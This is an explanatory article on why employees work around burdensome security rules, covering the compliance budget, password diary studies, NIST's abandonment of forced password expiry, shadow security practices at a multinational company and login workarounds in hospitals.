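# Workplace workarounds and shadow IT as responses to burdensome security rules

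## What a workaround is and what a security rule costs the worker

Workplace workarounds are ways employees get past security rules that interfere with their jobs. People lend each other passwords, wedge doors open and send files through personal accounts, usually with no wish to hurt the employer. In *Human Factors*, a chapter of the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge, Sasse and Rashid (2021) describe a situation that can lead to a workaround. An employee pricing a job for a customer needs a specialist's hourly rate, which is in a password-protected database. She has just come back from holiday and cannot remember the password. The help desk takes 20 minutes to answer, and she then has to think up and memorise a new password before she can look up the rate. If the customer also wants the quotation by noon and a colleague at the next desk is already logged in, she might use the colleague's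 login instead.

An employer's security policy is its set of written rules on how staff must protect its information, systems and premises. One rule might forbid staff to use each other's accounts. A control is a technical or physical measure that enforces a rule, such as a password prompt, a timeout, a lock or a blocked website. Many rules have no control behind them. In *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, a doctoral thesis at University College London, Kirlappos (2016) cites Pallas's earlier point that technical measures stop an act before it happens, whereas an organisation can enforce a written rule only afterwards, by catching and punishing whoever broke it.

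The quotation is her primary task, the work her employer pays her for and judges her on. Sasse and Rashid call security an "enabling task", one that protects the organisation's ability to carry on but produces nothing a customer would buy. They write that when the two tasks conflict, most people choose productivity because the organisation makes the same choice.

If she turns to her colleague's screen and looks up the rate, she has used a workaround, which is a way of getting the primary task done that departs from a rule or defeats a control, without intent to harm the organisation. Circumvention is the practice of using workarounds. Her workaround is credential sharing, which means using another person's password, card or logged-in session, or letting someone else use one's own. The colleague has therefore broken the rule too. If she had kept a private copy of the rates in a personal online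 account, that would be shadow IT, the use of hardware, software or online services for work without the IT department's approval. Sasse and Rashid mention another workaround, in which employees install software that jiggles the mouse pointer so that the screen never locks.

### Mistakes, ignorance and malice

People break the same rule for different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. Someone who means to lock the screen and forgets has made a slip. Sasse and Rashid, drawing on the psychologist James Reason, trace slips and lapses to failures of memory, attention or recognition. Persuasion doesn't address these failures, because the person never decided to break the rule.

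Breaking a rule out of ignorance is also different from working around it. Kirlappos describes a scheme by Alfawaz and colleagues that sorts employees by whether they know a rule and whether they follow it. Some employees who have never heard of the rule break it, while others follow it anyway because everyone around them does. Others know the rule and don't follow it. Workarounds belong in this last group, provided that the person is aware of what she is doing. Training may well help an employee who has never heard of the rule, but the woman with the quotation already knows it.

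Kirlappos uses Moore and colleagues' definition of malicious insiders as current or former employees, contractors or business partners who intentionally exceed or misuse their authorised access to steal confidential information. People who use workarounds differ from them in purpose, which is hard to see from outside. A salesman who copies the customer list to a private account so that he can work on Sunday leaves the same trace on the server as one who means to take it to a competitor. Good intentions also don't make the copy safer, because the organisation doesn't control how well the private account is protected.

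The remaining people know the rule, mean no harm and still break it. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in a paper also titled *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, set aside lack of awareness and divide the other cases into rules that take too much effort to follow and rules that staff cannot follow at all. Shadow security is their name for the protective measures that staff invent when they think they cannot follow the official ones. Das, Faklaris and colleagues review research on ordinary computer users in *The Security & Privacy Acceptance Framework (SPAF)* and similarly divide the barriers into awareness, motivation and ability. The best-known account of workarounds concerns the effort of following rules.

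### The compliance budget

Compliance cost is the time, effort, interruption or embarrassment that a rule imposes on the person who follows it. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two major commercial organisations about why they did or did not comply with security policies. Their reasons were the costs and benefits to themselves, whether experienced or expected, and the costs and benefits they perceived for the organisation. Beautement and colleagues used these findings to develop the idea of a compliance budget, the limited total of compliance cost that a worker will bear before starting to break rules. They wanted managers to treat it like a financial budget that they could overspend.

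Typing and remembering are only part of the burden. In *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, undated slides made after the 2008 paper, Sasse also lists the burden of failing at a security step, the delay it causes and the effort of restarting the interrupted work. Kirlappos cites work by Weirich on the social burden of refusing a colleague who asks for a password. The person who refuses may lose the colleague's trust, or look paranoid or like a poor team player.

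The benefits of following a rule are harder to feel. Compliance may spare the employee a reprimand and the firm a financial loss or a damaged reputation, but she has to guess how likely any of these is. According to Sasse's slides, the burden users perceived mattered more than the measurable burden. So a worker who once waited 20 minutes for the help desk may keep avoiding a system long after the help desk has improved.

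So far this is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. *Costs and benefits of authentication advice* (2020) attributes to Cormac Herley the argument that people who reject security advice are behaving rationally in economic terms. That argument can be applied to each rule separately, but under the budget model the burdens of different rules add up. CybSafe, a security vendor that sells products in this area, summarises the 2008 finding as a threshold beyond which compliance falls. Sasse and Rashid apply this to a single working day, in which people become more likely to bypass the next security step as the earlier ones add up.

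The numbers in this example are invented. A worker will tolerate ten minutes of security effort a day, and she meets four rules in the order listed below. Each rule's points represent the losses it prevents.

| Rule | Minutes a day | Value to employer (points) | Running total of minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retype the password when the screen locks (24 times, 10 seconds each) | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Log in separately to three internal systems | 3 | 2 | 7 |
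| Confirm a warning on each email from outside | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Encrypt the customer file before sending it | 4 | 10 | 13 |

She follows the first three rules, which takes nine minutes. Encryption would take four more and she has only one left, so she sends the file unencrypted. Her employer gets 6 of a possible 16 points, because encryption was worth 10, more than the other three rules together. She didn't think encryption was worthless, and would have encrypted the file if she had needed to send it first thing in the morning.

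If the employer abolished the three separate logins, the remaining rules would take exactly ten minutes and yield 14 points, the most possible within the budget. Alternatively, it could lengthen the timeout so that the screen locks six times a day instead of 24. The lock would then take one minute, and all four rules would fit, though an unattended screen would be somewhat less safe. Neither change alters the encryption rule. A manager who looked only at that rule and responded with a training course on encryption would be working on the wrong problem, and the course would use up more minutes.

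The example depends heavily on the order of the rules. If the worker could see the points column, she would save four minutes for the encryption. But she feels the effort of each step at once and has only a vague idea of its value, so there is no particular reason to expect her to drop the least valuable rules. Sasse and Rashid point out that safety procedures, diversity training and other regulatory duties draw on the same budget of patience, and they recommend that security specialists time each security task before introducing it.

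The ten-minute figure was not measured, and there is probably no single figure. Kirlappos notes that the budget may shrink when a deadline is close. Grossman (2009), in a column titled *Human factors*, reports Sasse's view that the burden varies between people and over time. Grossman's own example is that logging in to six machines twice a day is annoying but probably tolerable, while it becomes unbearable if each machine logs the user out after two minutes without typing. The length of the task also matters. Kirlappos reports that Brostoff and Sasse found in 2000 that users would not take even one minute to log in if they planned to use the system only briefly. Seventeen interviews can show what sort of thing people weigh, but not where the threshold lies or how sharp it is.

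### Habit, colleagues and impossible rules

The idea of a budget assumes that people decide whether to follow a rule, but they often follow rules without deciding. Sasse and Rashid observe that people carry out frequent tasks automatically. Someone who locks her screen by reflex uses very little of her budget, however long it takes. Habits can also weaken security. Sasse and Rashid write that once people have learned to dismiss an unreliable warning, it is hard to get them to take warnings seriously again, and they dismiss others that look similar. If that is right, an employer who removes the burden of a rule may not regain compliance, or not soon.

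The example that colleagues set is a more debatable omission. Kirlappos lists five influences on compliance from the 2008 paper: the design of the system, the organisation's security culture, awareness, monitoring and sanctions. The model includes other people through culture, but mainly as an influence on an individual's calculation. Colleagues can also affect behaviour more directly. Of the 118 employees whose interviews Kirlappos et al. analysed, 20 said that their colleagues' actions had pushed them to behave more securely. One described a teammate who swapped the mouse buttons and turned the display upside down on any computer left unlocked. A defender of the budget could count the prank as a cost of breaking the rule, and the awkwardness of refusing to share a password as a cost of following it. But if every social pressure can be counted as a cost in this way, it is difficult to name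 an observation that would be evidence against the model.

Some rules are impossible to follow, however much effort workers make. Kirlappos gives the example of employees who have passwords for 20 different systems and may neither write them down nor reuse them. Neither a larger budget nor a harsher penalty would help, because the limit is human memory. Whether a rule is too burdensome or impossible to follow also depends on the deadline. If a quotation is due at noon, a 20-minute password reset is a burden at nine o'clock, but at 11:50 it can't be finished in time.

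### How researchers find out about rule-breaking

People who break rules have reasons to keep quiet about it, so what researchers find depends a good deal on their method. Interviews are the best way to learn why someone did something, and the compliance budget is based on them, but they depend on memory, candour and who volunteers. Kirlappos and colleagues recruited through a company newsletter, with the encouragement of the chief information security officer, and scheduled the first 120 people to respond. They promised anonymity, paid each participant the equivalent of $40 and did not press anyone to confess. These precautions were sensible, but employees who answer such an invitation may care more about security than those who ignore it, and the number who mention a workaround unprompted does not show how many use it. Observers can notice things that people no longer notice themselves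 doing. Sasse and Rashid recommend combining observation with interviews by watching people at work and asking about each action as it happens. This is slow, and workers may behave better than usual when they are watched. Surveys reach far more people (Kirlappos had 2,129 survey responses beside his 200 interviews) and let researchers compare departments and build statistical models of what is associated with compliance. However, they record only what people say they do or would do.

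System logs record every user's actions and when they happened, but not the reasons for them, and they cover only rules backed by a control. A successful workaround can also make the logs inaccurate. Actions taken with a borrowed login appear under its owner's name, and a mouse-jiggler makes an absent employee appear active. Monitoring systems also raise many false alarms, which Kirlappos counts among the obstacles to detecting violations.

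Much of the literature on the compliance budget comes from one circle of researchers, so it needs some of this other evidence. Sasse co-wrote the 2008 paper, the 2014 interview study and the 2021 chapter, and she supervised Kirlappos's thesis, so agreement among these four works is weaker support than agreement among four independent ones would be. Logs would be particularly useful for testing whether the budget runs down over the day. If it does, the same person should break the same rule more often in the late afternoon than in the morning.

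## Office workers and passwords they cannot remember

Researchers studying passwords had an early chance to compare what security rules required of office workers with what the workers did. Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, collected 139 responses to a web questionnaire, about half from employees of a technology company and the rest from people in organisations around the world. They then interviewed 30 people at the technology company and a construction company. Adams and Sasse thought the password rules were themselves much of the reason workers broke them, while security departments tended to blame carelessness.

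Half of the respondents wrote their passwords down in some form. According to a footnote, the other half left the question blank, so everyone who answered it had written passwords down. The true share could therefore be anything from half to all. People who never wrote a password down may have skipped the question as irrelevant, while others may have preferred not to admit it. Half of the respondents also used linked passwords, such as a name followed by 1, then 2, then 3.

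Employees interviewed by Adams and Sasse blamed the rules for their insecure password habits. One man said he wrote his password down because he had to change it every month. Another employee said that constant changes led people to choose passwords that a cracking program could break in seconds. Adams and Sasse concluded that forced changes lowered an organisation's security overall. The interviews can't really establish that, since the study did not compare workplaces with and without forced changes.

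They are more convincing on how badly users and security staff understood each other. Security departments told users as little as possible, on the military principle that an attacker benefits from knowing how a defence works. Both companies let staff choose their own passwords but rarely explained how to choose a good one. One employee thought his wife's maiden name would be safe from strangers, which appalled the security department. A manager doubted that hacking was a problem because he had never seen any. Users took care over personnel files and email but often regarded customer databases and financial data as less sensitive. Many also thought their user names were secret, so they tried to memorise those too. Security staff took this behaviour as proof that users were "inherently insecure" and introduced stricter rules, which took more effort to follow.

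Staff sometimes wanted more security than they had. The construction company used group passwords even for personal information such as email, and its staff wanted individual ones, a complaint that carelessness doesn't explain. At the technology company, by contrast, people who worked in teams had individual passwords and wanted shared ones. Not all the workarounds were innocent. One user made certain transactions under other people's passwords so that, if anything went wrong, "they get it in the neck, not you".

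### What people wrote in their password diaries

A questionnaire can miss small steps that people forget by the evening. In *The True Cost of Unusable Password Policies*, Inglesant and Sasse (2010) asked 32 staff, 15 at a large university and 17 at a large financial firm, to record each use of a password for four or five working days, and then interviewed them about their entries. The diaries yielded 982 usable password events and 196 passwords, about six per person. Some of these were the same password recorded under several names, which left 144 different ones.

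Both employers forced staff to change their main password and required the same mixture of character types, but the other rules differed.

| | University | Financial firm |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 7 or 8 characters | At least 6 characters |
| Expiry | Every 4 months | Every 90 days |
| New password | Not similar to any of the last 12 | Not identical to any of the last 9 |
| Logging in | Same password, retyped for each service | One login for most systems |
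| Participants who wrote the main password down | 9 of 15 | 0 of 17 |

Inglesant and Sasse attribute the difference in the last row to the rule on similarity. Staff at the financial firm could make a small change to a password they already knew, whereas the university's staff had to invent and learn a new one. If they forgot it, a reset could take two hours to reach all the university's systems. One participant had put off changing a password because they were too busy to risk two hours without access.

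The comparison is suggestive, but 12 of the 17 participants at the financial firm were on its security team and were probably more careful about paper notes. The lenient rule also allowed weak passwords. At least three of the firm's five other participants described passwords that Inglesant and Sasse judged very weak, such as the name of an object on the desk with a number added.

Passwords on shared files were often worse, and the official rules did not cover them. Someone who had to send a monthly report in a hurry might use the name on a passing truck as its password and email that password to the recipient. Teams kept some file passwords for years because telling everyone a new one was too much trouble.

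The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes widely used security guidelines, studied its own employees a few years later. Steves, Chisnell and colleagues (2014) recruited 25 volunteers for *Authentication Diary Study* and obtained usable diaries from 23. The participants were asked to record every time they had to prove who they were over 24 hours, although recording those outside work was optional. They recorded 528 occasions, an average of 23 each, ranging from 4 to 40. Something went wrong on 48 occasions, half of which involved typing mistakes. The true total was probably higher, since seven people who recorded logins on the NIST campus left out showing a badge at the gate.

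Computers at NIST locked after 15 minutes without input. Ten of the 23 participants complained about this, some because the screen locked while they sat thinking in front of it. One employee used the travel system so rarely that its password had expired every time there were expenses to claim. Sixteen participants kept some record of their passwords, on paper or in a file.

Many participants had expected to log in more often than they did. Steves and colleagues suggest that memories of bad experiences inflate the estimate. One administrator once spent about three hours working out which old password a restored device had gone back to, while part of the network was down. This fits Sasse's view that the burden people perceive matters more than the one a researcher can time. Logins peaked at about nine in the morning, but the diaries didn't record broken rules, so they can't show whether a compliance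 budget runs down by the afternoon.

Much of what these employees did followed the rules and was not a workaround. NIST's policy allowed staff to write passwords down if they kept them safe, and the university's policy only told staff not to keep the user name and password together. Some NIST employees avoided logging in by working on paper or leaving a task until the next day. One mentioned the cheap gadgets that imitate a moving mouse, but preferred not to "beat the system". Security can slow work down without anyone breaking a rule, and an employer that counts only violations will miss these delays.

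More than half of the NIST participants were researchers with computer science backgrounds, and all were volunteers whose reports went to colleagues at their own employer. Sasse also co-wrote all three studies. The best independent evidence on passwords comes from a group that did not question users.

### How forced expiry was supposed to work

According to Adams and Sasse, the official reason for short password lifetimes is to limit the harm from undetected password theft. Suppose a thief obtains an employee's password on 1 March and quietly reads her email. He could continue for years if the password never expired, but if it expires on 31 March, he loses access that day unless he can work out the new one. Expiry doesn't prevent any harm he does before then.

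An employee who sees a warning that her password will expire is probably busy with something else. She needs a new password that the system will accept and she can remember. The easiest solution is to keep most of the old one and change a small part, such as a number at the end. Five of the NIST employees told interviewers that they kept a fixed portion and varied the rest. This follows the rule, but a thief who knows the old password has a good idea of the new one.

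Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested whether software could work out an account's later password from one earlier password. The University of North Carolina, which made its staff and students change passwords every three months, gave the researchers the password records of 10,374 closed accounts, without the account names. The records held 51,141 scrambled passwords from 2004 to 2009. The researchers recovered enough of these to run the test on 7,752 accounts.

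In an offline attack, where the attacker has a file to test guesses against and can make as many as he likes, the software found the new password for 41 percent of accounts, in under three seconds each on average. That rose to 63 percent where the user had made a small alteration before. A login page usually locks after a few wrong attempts, but even under that limit the software found the new password for 17 percent of accounts, with fewer than five guesses on average.

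Choosing a strong password protected people less than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues sorted the accounts by estimated password strength. The weakest fifth was the easiest to break, but the three strongest fifths were easier to break than the second weakest. The researchers suggest that people who had worked hard on a good password were unwilling to do it again, but say this needs testing.

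The 41 percent is probably too high for the university as a whole, since the researchers could only study accounts in which they had already cracked a password. Even if expiry would have stopped the thief in every account they left out, though, he would still have got back into about 31 percent of the total. Against this particular software, expiry did keep him out of most accounts, which is a real benefit. But every user had to change their password four times a year, and this helped only if someone had stolen the password, nobody had noticed and the thief wanted to come back.

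Adams and Sasse claimed that expiry makes people choose weaker passwords in the first place. Zhang and colleagues could not test this because they had no comparable records from a system without expiry. Employers could forbid new passwords that resemble old ones, as the university in the 2010 diary study did, but nine of the 15 participants there wrote the new password down.

### NIST reverses its advice

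When Inglesant and Sasse did their diary study, NIST recommended regular password changes. At the time of the 2014 study, its own staff still had to change their main password every 90 days. By then, researchers had begun to question much of the traditional advice. *Revisiting Password Rules* (Zhang-Kennedy, Chiasson and van Oorschot, 2016) reviewed the case against telling people to change passwords often, never reuse them and never write them down.

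NIST changed its position in the 2017 edition of its digital identity guidelines, which said that organisations "SHOULD NOT" require periodic password changes or impose composition rules, which demand a mixture of letters, digits and symbols. The capitals mark a recommendation that an organisation may depart from if it has a good reason. In its FAQ on the guidelines, *NIST Special Publication 800-63*, NIST explained that periodic changes gave a false sense of security, since attackers could make the same common alterations as users. It also wanted forced changes to be rare, so that people would not pick a weak password because they expected to replace it soon.

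*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Lefkovitz and colleagues, 2025) turned both recommendations into requirements in its July 2025 revision. It says that "Verifiers and CSPs SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically." Verifiers are the systems that check passwords, and CSPs (credential service providers) are the organisations that issue and manage login credentials. Verifiers "SHALL force a change", however, when there is evidence that someone has compromised the password. Verifiers and CSPs also "SHALL NOT impose other composition rules", such as requiring mixtures of character types.

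However, the revision raised the minimum length for a password used without a second proof of identity from 8 characters to 15, according to Rolling Thunder Security's unofficial summary, *NIST SP 800-63B Rev4*. A password used only with a second proof may still have 8. Fifteen characters are tedious to type if the screen locks every 15 minutes. But several of the NIST employees in 2014 said they would accept a long password if they needed only one, and one was willing to practise 20 digits.

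### Employers, password managers and passkeys

NIST cannot order private companies to drop password expiry, so a change in its guidelines does not show that employers changed theirs. Even government bodies had kept expiry rules. Slashdot's *Frequent Password Changes Are the Enemy of Security, FTC Technologist Says* reports that in 2016, a year before NIST's first reversal, Cranor, a technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission, challenged the commission's rule that staff change passwords every 60 days. The commission's chief information officer asked for research, and Cranor supplied the North Carolina study.

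The NIST guidelines have shown some signs of influence since then. Rolling Thunder Security reports that most institutional policy documents, including the payment card industry's standard, cite the guidelines or borrow their language. This gives employers a reason to follow them, though auditors may work from an older text for years. In *NIST password guidelines*, a March post on the website of the software vendor Optro, Vicente (2026) warned teams "still enforcing 90-day rotations" that they were out of step. A vendor can benefit from suggesting that its readers are behind, so the warning is weak evidence that password expiry was still common. A count of employers' password policies before and after 2017 would be much better evidence.

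Password managers remove most of the need for small alterations because they generate and store an unrelated password for each system. Steves and colleagues recommended that employers support them, although only four of their participants mentioned using one in the interviews. More relied on their web browser to remember passwords, and one of them was locked out of an account after moving to a new laptop. A password manager helps little with the password that unlocks the computer it runs on, which people may type most often.

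A passkey replaces the password with a cryptographic key stored on a phone, computer or security device. The user unlocks it with a fingerprint, a face or a PIN, and so has no password to forget or alter slightly every three months. Vicente writes that the 2025 revision recognises passkeys that sync between devices at the second of NIST's three assurance levels, and those tied to a single device at the third and highest. An employer can therefore abandon passwords and still follow the guidelines.

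Earlier replacements for passwords at NIST also had problems. One employee found a smartcard and PIN much easier than a long password, but the card was also the key to the building, and the employee stopped using it to log in after leaving it in the computer a few times and getting locked out. Another had a fingerprint reader that often failed, and had forgotten the backup password by the time it was needed. Passkeys may be more reliable, but they don't prevent someone from sharing access by leaving a session open for a colleague.

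## Shadow security in a multinational company

If the IT department takes weeks to create an account on a system an employee needs, she will probably borrow a colleague's, and an easier login wouldn't help. Delays like this came up often when researchers at University College London interviewed 118 employees of a multinational company. Kirlappos and colleagues introduced the term shadow security in 2014 with this study. The employees held junior and lower management posts in the US and the UK, in departments ranging from network maintenance to finance. They had volunteered through the company newsletter, and each interview lasted about 50 minutes. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013) identify the employer as a major energy company in *"Comply or Die" Is Dead*, an earlier paper from the same research.

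All 118 of these people understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 described something they did to protect it. Many also described breaking security rules, usually to get past a delay or an obstacle.

### Slow systems and blocked files

Forty-seven employees said that working securely slowed them down. One, who lacked the encrypted USB stick required for carrying files, used an ordinary stick and deleted the copy afterwards, which was quicker than following the policy.

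Slow IT support led 38 employees to devise their own solutions. Kirlappos's thesis, which analyses the same interviews, gives the example of someone sending a colleague a link to a document on a shared site. The colleague doesn't have permission to open it, so the sender emails a copy, which the site's controls don't cover.

Thirteen employees described people using colleagues' accounts while waiting for IT to set up their own. One recalled a new team member who used other people's logins for about four months and got his own access when he was about to leave. Another case involved an employee who was away for a month and let a colleague into their email because nobody else would have known what was arriving.

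Thirty-seven employees wrote down passwords, particularly for systems they used too rarely to remember the password. One kept a paper list because most systems required a different user name and password. The employee locked the list in a desk but admitted that it was probably next to the laptop.

Fifty-three employees said that a security measure had stopped them from doing a task. One, for example, could not receive work documents sent from outside the company. Forty-three used unapproved practices in such situations. One of them had been taught to ask the sender to change the file's extension, the letters after the dot that show the file type, so that the filter would let it in.

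Another employee carried two company laptops, a locked-down one for everyday work and a less restricted one on which they could install technical software. This may not have broken any rules, but it was tiring. Kirlappos and colleagues feared that such employees would exhaust their compliance budget and start travelling with only the less restricted laptop.

### Between compliance and defiance

The employee who deleted the files from the USB stick had broken the encryption rule but had tried to achieve its purpose. A yes-or-no measure of compliance would group this employee with someone who left the same files on a train. Kirlappos and colleagues wanted to separate the two, so they treat the first employee's behaviour as a third response, between following the policy and disregarding it. They call it shadow security because senior managers and security staff rarely see it.

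In another example from Kirlappos's thesis, an employee who sometimes had to give a colleague a login would reset the password as soon as possible afterwards. Another used an encrypted stick when travelling and an ordinary one in the office, presumably because a stranger is more likely to find a stick lost on a journey. By the thesis's count, 104 of the 118 had security practices of their own. Some were filling a gap, with no rule in mind. Fifteen employees behaved securely without knowing of a policy that required it, including one who kept confidential papers off the desk but didn't know of any policies.

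Only some of the workarounds count as shadow security, though. Renaming a file to get it past a filter protects nothing, and neither does using a colleague's login, unless somebody changes the password afterwards. Not all 43 employees who turned to unapproved practices were trying to protect their employer, since some just wanted to get a file.

### Waiting for permission

Access control, the system that determines who may open what, usually involves several people. An employee who needs a file asks for permission, a manager decides whether the job requires it, and an administrator changes the settings. In *How Users Bypass Access Control*, Bartsch and Sasse (2012) studied this process through the experiences of the same 118 employees. They attributed most of the problems to sometimes slow procedures for changing permissions and to decisions by inexperienced people. Employees responded by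 bypassing access control, for example by sharing passwords.

The company could be slow to remove access too. Nineteen employees worried about how well it tracked who had access to what. One said that five or six people who had left, or moved elsewhere in the business, still had a password. Borrowed logins make this harder to fix, because closing a former employee's account doesn't lock her out if she also knows a colleague's password.

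Bartsch and Sasse recommend that employers monitor password sharing as a sign of trouble with permissions. If half a team uses one person's login, the employer should find out what the others can't reach with their own. They also recommend a lighter procedure for changing permissions, although people who get access easily may collect more than they need. According to Kirlappos's thesis, 24 employees at the same company said that oversharing of information was common, and one worried that three or four hundred staff might be able to see a shared site.

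### Rules made by line managers

Much of what employees knew about security came from their own teams. Sixty-two told Kirlappos and colleagues that the company did not communicate adequately about security, and 57 said they worked out with their manager or colleagues what security messages meant. In one team, a colleague ran a workshop on choosing passwords. In another, the team leader introduced the policy and gave a tour of the site to show what staff could and couldn't do. Eighteen employees relied on their managers for advice about sharing information, and 29 said that managers controlled access to data.

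The company gave managers this work without preparing them for it. The three managers in the study said they had received no security training. One supposed that the team's security awareness was part of the job but could not recall any guideline that said so. Another, who was responsible for financial data, decided personally what was appropriate. Three managers is a very small sample, but other employees' accounts are consistent with theirs. In Kirlappos's thesis, 16 employees said that security advice and behaviour varied with the location and the manager. One employee described a habit as "not policy, my own best practice".

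Managers also have work to get done, so when a new recruit has no login, they may let her use someone else's rather than leave her idle. Some of the managers in *"Comply or Die" Is Dead* regarded this as common and acceptable until the recruit's own access came through. The recruit learns early that her team works this way, and she will probably lend her own login to the next newcomer. Kirlappos and colleagues call the result a security micro-culture, meaning a team's own security habits, which may differ from company policy and from the habits of other teams. Reminding the recruit of the company's rule may not change much, because she is following her manager when she breaks it.

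### Reports without an answer

Eight employees told Kirlappos and colleagues that nobody seemed to take any notice of the concerns they raised. One had complained about memory sticks and had separately reported that a contractor's laptop still held all the information of the director who had used it before. Thirteen others saw no attempt to improve security.

Eight out of 118 is a small share, but most of the 118 may never have reported anything. The share of reports that got an answer would be more useful, but the study does not give it. A lack of reports can also mislead a security department, because employees who have found a way round a control have no reason to complain about it. Kirlappos and colleagues therefore warn employers not to take a lack of complaints as proof that a control is working.

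### How far to trust the counts

The figures from 2014 count the people who mentioned each behaviour, and Kirlappos's thesis gives very different totals for the same 118 interviews.

| What employees described | Kirlappos and colleagues, 2014 | Kirlappos's thesis, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Security slowed their work | 47 | 88 |
| Using colleagues' accounts while waiting for access | 13 | 61 |
| Writing passwords down | 37 | 45 |
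| Unapproved practices when security blocked a task | 43 | 7 |
| Managers controlled access to data | 29 | 87 |
| Nobody responded to concerns they raised | 8 | 8 |

Part of the difference probably comes from how Kirlappos sorted the answers. The seven people in the fourth row got round email filters and blocked websites. The thesis has a separate count of 83 people who kept files on laptops or USB sticks, or sent them by email, because of trouble with connections, storage or shared drives. The rise in the number for borrowed accounts, from 13 to 61, is harder to explain, since both works use the same example of the man who waited four months.

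Even 61 may be too low. The average employee discussed only about 20 of the 47 topics that came up across the interviews, so some may have borrowed logins without mentioning it. Kirlappos says in a footnote that the figures probably understate how common the behaviour was. *"Comply or Die" Is Dead* reports that 50 percent of employees shared passwords and 53 percent had used personal unencrypted USB drives, but it draws on only a subset of the interviews, which it numbers at 126. Across the publications, the share of employees who described borrowing or sharing logins at this company ranges from 11 to 52 percent.

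All 118 participants understood the importance of security, but this is weak evidence about the whole workforce because volunteers may care more about security than their colleagues do. They may also have kept quiet about some of the rules they broke. The study may therefore overstate employees' goodwill and understate their rule-breaking.

Employees also had a reason to blame the company for the breaches they admitted. Someone who shares a password for convenience can say instead that getting access takes too long. Records of access requests would show how long people actually waited, and whether the teams with the longest waits shared the most logins.

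The researchers also ran a survey, which had drawn 1,256 responses when *"Comply or Die" Is Dead* appeared. The survey described conflicts between security and work and asked people to rank four ways of resolving each one. In one scenario, a group had to share many files before a deadline, but some members lacked permission, and setting up access took about a week. The most popular choice, picked by 32.6 percent, was to email the restricted files to everyone in the group. The same respondents rated this 4 out of 5 for severity. In their comments, most described the consequences of not finishing the work as certain and severe, and the security risk as only possible.

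That is useful evidence that people will knowingly take what they consider a serious risk to finish a job on time. But all four options broke the rules, so the survey can show which violation people would choose but not how many would have waited the week.

Another question, about people without visitor badges who slipped through a barrier behind someone else, shows why stated intentions need checking. Kirlappos's thesis reports that 57 percent of the 359 employees who answered said they would confront such people. In the interviews, however, 58 of the 118 employees played down the need to challenge strangers, saying that the strangers had a right to be there or that somebody else would challenge them.

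### A second company

*"Shadow Security" as a Tool for the Learning Organization* (2015) reports more shadow security practices, based on interviews in a different organisation. Kirlappos's thesis describes a second company in more detail, using 82 interviews. The same research group asked very similar questions in both companies, so the second study is not an independent check, but the differences between the companies are informative.

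Access was quicker to arrange in the second company, and 43 employees said this reduced the need to share passwords. Twenty-nine said the same of easy password resets. The company had also provided a password manager, and 38 employees said it spared them from writing passwords down. But 52 said it did not work with every system, and they went back to writing passwords down. Employees could connect reliably to the company's network from outside but had too little storage on it, so they backed up their files on personal drives, some of which were unencrypted.

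These are employees' own accounts, but they fit better with the idea that workarounds arise where employees meet obstacles than with the idea that the two workforces differ in character. They also suggest that a partly effective remedy may shift a workaround rather than end it.

### Home-made protection and untested remedies

Kirlappos and colleagues do not recommend leaving employees to protect the company in their own way. They warn that home-made measures create a false sense of security, because employees may misunderstand the risk. Some of the employees in *"Comply or Die" Is Dead* thought that deleting a file from a USB stick was adequate protection, but deletion usually removes only the record of where the data is, so anyone who finds the stick may be able to recover the data. Others thought the Windows password protected the files on their laptops, although it only controlled who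 could log in. Employees also rarely considered that a personal USB stick might bring malicious software into the company.

An employee who trusts deletion to protect files on a USB stick may use it for the most sensitive ones, which they might have kept off a stick they knew was unprotected. If a manager recommends the practice, a whole team may adopt it, and the security department may not find out until somebody loses a stick.

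Kirlappos and colleagues propose starting by making rules easier to follow. They want employers to involve staff in designing security, measure the burden of a control after introducing it, and train line managers for the role they already have. *"Comply or Die" Is Dead* makes more specific suggestions, including larger network drives, an encrypted USB stick for every employee and single sign-on, which lets staff use one login for several systems. It recommends awareness campaigns only after such changes, and questions whether threats achieve much. It gives the example, from an unpublished study, of a company that declared any breach of its main security rules grounds for instant dismissal. Enforcing this would have meant dismissing half of the workforce every month.

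When the 2014 paper appeared, the researchers were still negotiating with companies to try out their solutions. Kirlappos's thesis describes a later attempt to do so, during a six-month placement at the second company. The placement produced eight recommendations, including better file storage and a password manager that worked with every system. Because only four months remained by then, the head of security asked Kirlappos to concentrate on the security messages that the company sent to staff. The company's Security Council liked the plan, which was to send fewer messages, make them more relevant to each job and measure whether behaviour changed.

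The person responsible for the messages then left on an international placement, and finding a replacement took two months. Kirlappos needed data from several departments to measure any change, but only the IT helpdesk provided it. Telling employees not to back up files on personal drives made little sense because the company had no spare server space to offer them. A contractual dispute between suppliers delayed a pilot of encrypted USB sticks until after the placement ended. The remedies therefore remained untested, and the company went back to sending security messages without checking whether they had any effect.

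## Hospital staff who share logins and skip barcode scans

Doctors and nurses face much the same password and timeout rules as office workers, but they move between shared computers all day, often with a patient waiting. In *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (2015), Koppel, Smith and colleagues describe dozens of ways medical workers get around security rules. The researchers interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers, shadowed some of them, and interviewed 19 security experts, technology executives and IT workers. They also collected reports from medical discussion lists and other publications. Some examples rest on one person's account, and the study doesn't show how common each workaround is.

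Staff often left shared passwords in plain view. Whole hospital units used a single password for a medical device and taped it to the device. Staff also wrote the lock codes of emergency supply rooms on the doors so that colleagues who forgot the code could still get supplies.

One hospital's computers had proximity sensors that ended a session when the user moved away, so clinicians put styrofoam cups over the sensors to stay logged in. At another hospital, the most junior member of a medical team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard to prevent timeouts.

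Permissions caused trouble because clinical jobs change often. Residents, who are doctors training in a specialty, move to a different service every 30 days. If their access covers only one service, someone has to change it each time they move, and a resident can then no longer open a former patient's record if a colleague asks about that patient. In some hospitals, nurses sometimes logged in as doctors.

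Nurses also kept a paper list of their tasks for all their patients, known as the "nurse's brain". It might include remarks they didn't want in the formal record, such as a warning about a patient's unpleasant mother. Hospitals told nurses to throw away paper notes that were not in the electronic system, but one nurse said she would be lost without hers.

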